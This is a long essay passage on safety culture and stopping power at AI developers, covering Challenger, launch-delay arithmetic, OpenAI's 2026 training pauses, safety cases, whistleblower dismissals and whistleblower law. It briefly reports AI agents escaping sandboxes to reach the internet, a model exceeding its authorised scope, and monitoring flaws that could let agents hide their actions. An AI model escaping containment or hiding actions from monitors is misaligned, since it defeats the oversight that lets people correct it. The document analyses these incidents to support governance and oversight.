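In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures before the accident. Many other accounts blame managers who knew the danger and broke the rules to keep to the schedule, and Vaughan had much the same idea when she started her research. She attributed the accident to the "normalisation of deviance", a gradual process in which people come to accept as normal something they would once have treated as a warning. O-ring damage first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in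 1981, although the design allowed for none. Engineers studied it, decided that a safety margin remained, and approved the next flight. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment, and they compared the next piece of damage with what they had already accepted.

This disagreement affects what a firm should do. If rule-breaking caused the accident, stricter rules and a veto for honest engineers might have prevented it. If Vaughan is right, the person with the veto may see nothing to object to. Thiokol's own engineers had approved flights after earlier damage. But not everyone had grown used to the danger. Boisjoly had warned in a memo six months before the accident that a failed joint could kill the crew. Vaughan accepts that NASA was under pressure to launch, but she thinks the pressure had shaped what people regarded as reasonable, so they didn't see themselves as gambling. Her account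 seems strongest for the five years before the accident, while the burden of proof explains more about the final evening.

### When estimates run from 1% to 10%

An invented example shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Delaying a chatbot that has a fault would cost $20 million, and the fault could cause $1 billion in harm. If the delay would remove the fault, it is worth its cost whenever the chance of harm is above 2%, because 2% of $1 billion is $20 million.

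| Chance of harm | Expected harm | Net gain from delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | −$10 million |
| 2% | $20 million | 0 |
| 10% | $100 million | $80 million |

The testers' estimates of the chance of harm run from 1% to 10%, so nobody can show whether it is above or below 2%. The firm therefore delays if the product team must show that the chatbot is safe, and launches if the testers must show that it is dangerous.

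Delay is the better choice with these numbers. A needless delay costs $10 million on average, while a mistaken launch costs $80 million. If the true chance must be either 1% or 10%, launching makes sense only when the probability that it is 10% is below one in nine.

The advantage can disappear if the firm learns nothing while it waits. Suppose each month of delay costs another $20 million, and after five months the estimates still run from 1% to 10%. The delay has then cost $100 million, as much as the expected harm at the highest estimate. A firm that puts the burden on the product team therefore also needs a plan for narrowing the estimates and someone with the authority to end the wait.

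The result also changes when the firm doesn't have to pay for all the harm, as the value of a testing hour did. If the firm would pay for only $200 million of the harm and users would bear the rest, its break-even chance rises to 10%, and its managers have no financial reason to delay at any estimate in the range. This is a strong argument for giving some power to stop a release to people whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

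### What stopped OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI paused or held back its most capable models several times in 2026. It announced the first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes that pause to the Hugging Face attack and to test results for Astra, a model the company hadn't yet released.

OpenAI acted on those results within days. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that recent internal evaluations pointed to large advances in coding and hacking. These evaluations and experts' assessments led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the higher of its two danger levels. A model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*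 (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. A firm that applied the same rule to the chatbot would delay its release.

The August pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August while it did smaller trials. Sam Altman said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). The same article mentions a Financial Times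 report that OpenAI had dissolved the team that tested for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, saying that the research leaders for each kind of risk now reported to its head of safety.

The findings about Astra changed the terms of its release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI said that further evaluations had convinced it that the model was at the Critical level. It released Astra two days later with what its *Safety overview* calls significantly stronger protections. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This compromise also had commercial advantages, because OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the rules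 before any model reached the Critical level. In mid-August, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company still said it was planning an update.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Testing influenced how this pause ended, though no tester's report had prompted it. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and the agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. The company made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI published its account of the exercise, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, three weeks later.

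OpenAI itself decided that the repairs were good enough to resume frontier AI training. METR and Redwood Research had separately found flaws in its monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

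Test findings seem to have mattered most for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It isn't clear who first proposed holding the model back, or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it.

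Two circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to stop the release. GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier, so the company already had a new product to sell, and another escape so soon after the one in July would have been very damaging. Without those circumstances, the same finding might not have stopped the release.

### Making developers argue for safety

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter burden of proof for training, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years,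 and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that checks whether each research job has permission to run. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), any job that uses AI agents must link to an approved safety case. If the system fails, it refuses all requests. Once someone decides to stop a job, the job's output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI also says it now requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before public release. These measures make stopping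 the default, but software can check only that someone approved a safety case, not whether the case is sound.

A safety case can be approved and still be badly flawed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. The process rightly required proof that the aircraft was safe, but nobody had tried hard enough to find flaws in that proof. Red teamers could look for such flaws at an AI firm if it let them attack the argument for a model's safety as well as the model itself.

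Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Each firm would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability, so that careful firms wouldn't fall behind careless ones. OpenAI suggested setting the levels partly by how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist conceded that laboratories can't easily compare their figures. OpenAI did not say who would enforce the rule.

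### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic had tried to bind itself without waiting for an industry rule. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early policies from three developers and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment.

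Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead committed to publishing plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful firms would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would turn promises like its own into rules for everyone, but most hadn't. Its tests had also proved less decisive than it expected in 2023, and it often couldn't show whether a model was dangerous. With such inconclusive tests, a firm that had promised to wait for proof of safety could have to pause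 for a very long time.

The competition argument also changes the result in the chatbot example. If a competitor's product would cause four-fifths of the harm anyway, the delay prevents only $200 million of harm, and the break-even chance again rises from 2% to 10%. The arithmetic is correct, but every firm can make the same argument about its competitors, and each judges for itself whether it has a lead.

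OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception for competition. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must say publicly that it has done so, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic has still delayed some of its work since it changed the policy. According to TechCrunch, by December 2026 it had decided to postpone the first main stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, and it said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. Outsiders can't count on voluntary delays, and they couldn't fully count on the earlier promise either, since the company was able to rewrite it.

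### How stopping power can fail

Executives can control a veto by choosing who holds it. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and choose its chair, so a member who wants to stay has some reason not to cause them trouble. Altman helped lead the board's first safety committee in May 2024, according to CIO Dive, and OpenAI announced a committee without him four months later. Longer terms and a rule that only the board can remove members would help the advisory group. But even an independent committee depends on the information it receives. Company leaders brief OpenAI's committee on the safety tests, though it also meets safety staff.

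A person with a veto may overuse it if the firm blames them for harm but not for needless delay. One way to limit this comes from Toyota's factories, where a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. Similarly, an AI firm could let any tester hold a launch for three days, during which an executive would have to answer her in writing. Only the board's committee could extend the hold. With nine days left, the chatbot's tester could have used this rule to make someone read her report, but it wouldn't have given her control of the launch date.

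A veto can also become a formality. After serious O-ring damage on a flight in April 1985, NASA's booster programme imposed a launch constraint, so no shuttle could fly until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. The booster manager waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's last. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could also become a formality if most alerts are false and staff get used to dismissing them.

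A veto that nobody uses is hard to interpret. Product teams may be fixing faults early to avoid it, or the person who holds it may be afraid to use it. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's board committee has ever overruled an executive on a release. A firm could help outsiders judge whether its veto works by publishing how often someone asked for a stop, who answered and what happened next, without describing the faults.

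Giving a tester a veto may make developers even more willing to leave safety to her, and a product manager may treat her silence as approval. It is therefore probably better for the product team to write and sign the safety case and for the testers to challenge it. The manager then remains responsible for the launch even if no tester objects. A veto also leaves the tester more exposed, because people will blame her for harmful launches she let through, and colleagues who lost a bonus because of a delay will know she caused it.

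## Speaking up and protection from retaliation

A tester may never report a fault that would delay a launch if she expects her colleagues to punish her for the delay. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit errors and raise problems without being punished. On such a team, the contract tester at the chatbot company could say in the weekly meeting that she had spent two days attacking the wrong version, or that the launch plan looked reckless, and still expect the company to renew her contract.

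Psychological safety differs from comfort, because people who don't fear one another may argue a lot, and a team may be pleasant to work in only because nobody mentions problems. It also doesn't entitle a tester to get her way, since the product manager can hear her out, disagree and launch. Legal protection is separate too. It comes from outside the team and mostly helps after someone has retaliated, so a tester who could win a lawsuit in three years may still keep quiet today. A tester who trusts her own team completely may also lose her job because of a decision by executives she has never met.

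### The units that reported more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, came to the subject of speaking up through a study of drug errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared eight units in two hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts and asking staff, while Edmondson surveyed the staff about their managers and teamwork. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but they had more errors on record.

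The most likely explanation was that staff in these units hid fewer mistakes. Charts don't show every mistake, so the investigators depended partly on what nurses told them. An observer who knew neither the survey results nor the error counts found that nurses in some units discussed mistakes openly, while those in others expected blame. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors.

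Eight units are a very small sample, and Edmondson arrived at this explanation after seeing the numbers. Patients in the better-led units may also have needed more drugs, which would give nurses more chances to make errors. She examined the idea more directly in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer. Members rated statements about their team, such as that it held mistakes against people. Teams that felt safer discussed errors and asked for help more often, and outside observers rated teams that did these things as performing better. Success may also make a team feel safe, so the study doesn't prove which came first.

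The hospital result matters to anyone who counts findings. Suppose the chatbot company's staff notice 100 faults in one quarter and report 20. The company then replaces a manager who shouted at people who brought bad news. In the next quarter, the staff notice only 80 faults but report 56. Reports have nearly tripled although the product has improved, so an executive who wanted the count to fall would wrongly conclude that the product had got worse. More reports can also mean a worse product, but a rise is more likely to reflect openness if it consists mainly of small faults and staff's own mistakes, and users' complaints haven't risen.

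Nurses were mostly reporting their own errors or those of close colleagues. A red-teamer mostly reports other people's errors, so feeling safe to speak up within the red team isn't enough. She also needs to know how the developers and their managers will react.

### When objecting is the job

Firms pay red-teamers to object, which may protect them from retaliation but may also lead people to discount their objections. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues studied a similar problem in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They had people discuss an issue with someone who took a minority view. In some groups, this person sincerely disagreed. In others, the researchers assigned someone to play devil's advocate, and the other members either didn't know her real opinion, knew she believed the case she was making, or knew she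 didn't. People who had faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who had faced any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

The devil's advocate who believed her own case had less effect than the sincere dissenter, even though they held the same opinion, apparently because everyone knew she was playing a role. A product manager may discount a red-teamer's objections in the same way, because red-teamers are expected to object.

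The experiment measured how well people thought, not whether they reversed a decision, and the dissenters had only arguments to offer. If a tester has a transcript of the chatbot praising skipped meals, it matters much less whether anyone thinks she is sincere. It probably matters more when she says how serious the fault is, because a transcript can't settle that.

A firm could therefore let testers choose which findings to argue for instead of requiring them to object to every release. If a tester accepts nine launches and says she personally wouldn't ship the tenth, her colleagues learn more than if she had opposed all ten. The firm could also invite doubts from developers, who aren't paid to disagree. The drawback is that sincere dissent leaves people more exposed to retaliation, because a tester who has said what she personally believes can't later say she was only doing her job.

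### Two exits from Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team, which studied the harm the company's technology could do. Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues (2022), in *An AI ethics ‘David and Goliath’*, note that Gebru and Mitchell had some leeway to criticise Google. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the racist and sexist language they can absorb. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

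Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper fell short of the company's standard for publication. He argued that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that reviewers got one day instead of the required two weeks. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised its diversity efforts to colleagues. Gebru considered these reasons a cover for censorship. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that reviewers had checked his own papers only for sensitive information, never for how well they covered earlier research. If that was normal, Google held Gebru to a standard it didn't usually apply, which is better evidence of unfair treatment than the quality of the paper.

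Mitchell then used a program to search her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Many firms would fire someone for that regardless of her opinions, and the employees whose data she had copied had a legitimate complaint. But the evidence she was gathering was against her employer, and she may have doubted that Google would preserve it. If a neutral person had had the power to secure the records, she would not have needed to copy them.

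The two sides agree about much of what happened and disagree mainly about Google's motives. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's exit. Ryan and colleagues report that the two departures upset both the remaining ethics staff and researchers elsewhere. Google later promised new procedures for sensitive departures.

### Paying people not to criticise

Gebru and Mitchell could at least give their side in public. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement terms, which forbade them to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo also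 told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what employees could publish.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked AI companies for four commitments:

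- They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk.
- They would let staff report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

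According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline". A hotline is useful to an employee whose manager is breaking the company's rules, but less useful to one who thinks the company itself is being reckless, because her report goes to the organisation whose judgment she doubts.

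The commitment on confidential information is the hardest to accept, because each employee could decide that the other channels had failed, and she might be wrong. However, a firm that rejects it entirely is asking staff to keep quiet about a danger even after the board and the regulators have ignored their warnings.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 concerned the same line between warning people and leaking. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, Mikita Balesni worked on tests of whether models behave as intended, and Tomek Korbak was the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. All three had argued that AI firms should make sure people can still read a model's written reasoning, because reading it is one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour.

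On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that security staff suspected three safety researchers of giving secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to the article, the staff found that some of the researchers had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with him automatically. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI fired all three on 1 October, in meetings held at the same hour.

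The researchers say that they received nothing in writing, and that the company told each of them something different.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules during the inquiry |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety groups | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared |
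| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's safety committee and two other oversight groups. In it, they deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say damaged their efforts to get companies to agree limits on hard-to-monitor designs. They ask OpenAI to go ahead with its plans for outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning readable, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything.

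OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. It said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied dismissing them or anyone else for raising concerns. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself a problem.

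#### Which account is stronger?

Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Associated Press, 2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person. But an inquiry that looked at three people's phones and email could easily have found three different breaches. OpenAI also had reason to look for the source of a leak about its model designs, which competitors would like to copy.

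Because the messages were deleted, it's hard for OpenAI to prove that they contained secrets or for the researchers to prove that they didn't. Korbak says that deleting messages is basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That's plausible, but it's a poor practice for an official inquiry whose records other people may need to check.

The weakest part of OpenAI's position is the missing explanation. Privacy is a good reason not to publish an employee's misconduct, but it doesn't explain why the company would withhold the details from the employee herself. A lawyer might have advised OpenAI to say as little as possible, so its silence doesn't show that it had no case.

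OpenAI had already fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over leaks in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, the company had earlier warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. This pattern could mean that OpenAI uses its information rules against critics, or that safety researchers break those rules more often because their work involves more contact with outsiders.

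The public evidence doesn't rule out a less sinister possibility, which Balesni himself has mentioned. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as saying that part of him wishes it had been "just a badly executed investigation" by paranoid people who were short of sleep.

#### What Congress asked

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November.

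Their letter also cites a New York Times report about two other employees, who warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If the report is accurate, it is much better evidence that deadlines contributed to the incident than anything in OpenAI's account. It also shows the limits of psychological safety, because these employees spoke up, and the letter doesn't claim that anyone punished them, but the company carried on as before.

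### Why colleagues fall silent whoever is right

If OpenAI fired the three for their opinions, their former colleagues have a reason to keep quiet. They also have a reason if OpenAI is telling the truth, because they don't know what the three did wrong and so can't be sure of avoiding it.

Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed her. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the company punished her three colleagues for talking to evaluators. If it did, she thinks she would have a one-in-five chance of losing her job for speaking frankly to evaluators herself. Speaking frankly then carries a 5% risk of dismissal and an expected loss of $100,000, with no personal gain. She may well stay silent even though she thinks OpenAI's account is probably true. A clear explanation of the rule her colleagues had broken would reduce her fear more than a general assurance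 about openness.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise concerns. He is hardly a neutral source, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. The company says safety debates take place there every day. Both could be right, since employees may argue freely in meetings and still avoid METR. Before the dismissals, 394 employees signed a public petition for slower development, according to Korbak and colleagues. But signing alongside hundreds of others is much safer than telling an evaluator something only a few people know.

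Some silence is desirable, because information rules exist to stop people passing on secrets. But it does harm when staff also stop saying things the rules allow. Wang fears that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. If they are, the embedded assessors who began work at OpenAI that autumn would learn less than they should from the experts around them.

### What the law covers

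California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important American law for testers at the leading firms. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the most powerful models. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law covers reports that the company has broken SB 53, and warnings of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

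The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and pass reports and responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

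In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has extended to breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Firms with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. People may also go straight to the authorities. They may go public if the authorities don't act in time, or if there is reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. But the directive protects only people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach, which leaves out conduct that is dangerous but lawful.

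No federal law in the United States protects AI workers specifically. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this its most valuable feature, because many of the worst risks of advanced AI aren't illegal yet. They note that Congress has long used the same standard for government employees, and that most state laws, except New York's, protect only people who report illegal conduct.

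Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the House version went to a committee in May 2025, which hadn't begun to amend and vote on it by late November 2026. A nearly identical text is an amendment to the annual defence bill. Any version that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

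| | Contract testers | Danger that breaks no law | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Only if catastrophic | The company and the authorities |
| EU directive | Yes | No | The company, the authorities and, under conditions, the public |
| Grassley's bill (not law) | Yes, according to The Legal 500 | Yes | The company and the government |

SB 53 would not protect the counselling chatbot's tester. She is a contractor, her client has probably never trained one of the most powerful models, and dangerous diet advice isn't a catastrophic risk under the law's definition. In Europe she would be protected, but only if she reasonably believed the fault breached the AI Act or another law on the directive's list. Grassley's bill would protect her best, if a court agreed that the advice was a substantial and specific danger to public health.

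SB 53 fits the three OpenAI researchers much better, since they worked on severe risks. It would probably protect them if they warned their managers that unreadable reasoning could lead to catastrophe. It wouldn't protect them if they told Greenblatt the same thing over Signal, because outside evaluators aren't on the law's list of recipients. This gap is awkward now that the leading firms are inviting evaluators in.

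An employer's motive is hard to prove under any of these laws. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her objection. A court can hear both accounts under oath, but that takes money and time. Grassley's bill offers no financial reward for reporting, unlike the US programme for people who report securities fraud. A reward could make up for lost shares, although it might also attract weak complaints, as bug bounties do.

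### Secrets and warnings

Companies have good reasons for confidentiality besides keeping attack methods from criminals. A leaked model design may help a careless competitor catch up, and users' conversations are private. But people whom a dangerous system might harm have no say in what the company keeps secret.

Staff can often describe a danger without revealing secrets, as Balesni says he did when he shared his proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt. A sensible rule would let staff disclose what someone needs to understand and check a danger, starting with the recipients who could do the least harm with the information. For most findings, staff would first tell the company's board or a regulator, and would tell the public only if they fail to act.

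Checking a claim is much harder when the secret itself is the danger. If a new design makes a model's reasoning unreadable, nobody can check that properly without learning something about the design. Even Anthropic's arrangement with METR excludes model architecture, because the company considers the risk of a leak too high. The precaution is reasonable, but it excludes the subject that most worried the three researchers. A government evaluator with secure premises, or one or two individuals bound by strict confidentiality, could examine such claims with less risk than a newspaper article would create.

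### How to tell whether a dismissal was fair

Outsiders can judge an employer's procedure more easily than its motives, which they will rarely know enough to judge. Three tests of procedure would have helped in both the Google and the OpenAI disputes.

The first is whether the employee received written reasons, specific enough for her to answer, before the decision was final. The OpenAI researchers say they got none. The company needn't publish the reasons, and it can leave out how it detected the breach. Putting the reasons in writing makes it harder for the company to substitute a better explanation later, and it also protects an honest employer from being suspected of doing so.

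The second is independent review. Someone who doesn't report to the managers involved should see all the evidence, including confidential material, and have the power to reverse the dismissal. At OpenAI this could be a member of the board's safety committee or an outside arbitrator whom both sides accept. The reviewer should ask how the company treated other people who broke the same rule. If ten engineers used Signal for work and only the critics lost their jobs, the rule probably wasn't the real reason. If the company also dismissed an engineer who had never criticised anything, its account is much more believable. The same comparison helps when an employee hears that she is under investigation and quickly files a safety complaint to protect herself, because the reviewer would ask how the company treats others in her position.

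A review can take two months, and a company that suspects a leak can't leave an employee with full access for that long. It can suspend her access while continuing her pay and share vesting until the reviewer decides. That may be expensive, but few cases should need it.

The third test is whether the rules for contact with outside evaluators were clear before anyone broke them. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing them during the inquiry. Publishing the relevant policy, with the date it took effect, would settle part of this dispute without revealing anything about the three. A usable policy would name the approved messaging tools, the subjects staff may discuss freely, the subjects that need permission, and a person who must answer requests for permission within a day. It would also need to cover the situation in which employees most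 need clear rules, when they want to tell an evaluator something their managers would prefer to keep quiet.

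## How a firm's culture changes, and how to tell

In a day, a firm can write a clear policy on talking to evaluators, but its staff may take years to trust it. In Schein's terms, managers can change visible practices and stated values much more easily than unspoken assumptions.

### Beliefs first or rules first

In one account of cultural change, beliefs change first. Leaders explain why safety matters, promote people who agree, and set an example, and staff then work out better practices for themselves. For example, the chief executive of the counselling-chatbot company might read out the transcript in which the chatbot praised a tester for skipping meals, and product managers would then start calling testers in earlier without being required to.

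In the rival account, culture change starts with rules and rewards. The company might refuse to fund a product until a tester had reviewed its design. Product managers could resent this at first, then notice that early reviews save them from fixing problems late, and eventually find it odd to start a product without one.

Michael Beer and two colleagues followed six large companies for four years and concluded in *Why Change Programs Don't Produce Change* (1990) that company-wide campaigns to change attitudes rarely worked. They found that giving people new roles and responsibilities for solving a specific problem worked better, and that their attitudes changed later.

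A car plant in Fremont, California, provides similar evidence. General Motors closed it in 1982 and reopened it two years later jointly with Toyota, using Toyota's methods and mostly the same workers. John Shook, who helped train them, wrote in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that absenteeism fell from about 20% to 2%. He concluded that the new way of working had changed the culture. But the workers had lost their jobs for two years, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate with any new system.

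A firm could test the two accounts by introducing a rule in some teams six months before others and watching all of them. If beliefs come first, teams with convinced managers will change before the rule reaches them and keep the practice if it lapses, while sceptical teams will comply only on paper. If rules come first, even sceptical teams will change their behaviour when the rule takes effect, and their opinions will shift months later. Surveys alone would be weak evidence, because employees soon learn which answers their managers want. Teams' behaviour when nobody is checking would be more informative.

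### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft's security programme shows how the two accounts can mix. In 2001 the computer worms Code Red and Nimda hit the company's products, and some customers reconsidered using its web-server software. Michael Howard, a security specialist there, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that a small group was already advising product teams on security but couldn't reach enough of them. In October the team building .NET, a set of tools for writing software, showed him bugs it had found. The team then paused development, trained everyone in security and looked for more bugs. In December Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, and gave him a book on the subject.

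Bill Gates told all Microsoft staff in an email on 15 January 2002 that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), which prints the memo in full, suggested that it might be a public-relations smokescreen. A week later, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging Microsoft by what it achieved, though progress on trustworthiness is harder to judge than progress on a list of features.

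Microsoft then largely stopped work on its next server product, Windows Server 2003, for about a month of training and review. A slide on the USENIX website cites a New York Times report that 7,000 programmers would stop development for February, while TechSpective's *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014) says the company trained nearly 10,000 developers. The Times figure was a plan, so the programme may have grown. Howard later told Network World that security problems had delayed the product by nine months.

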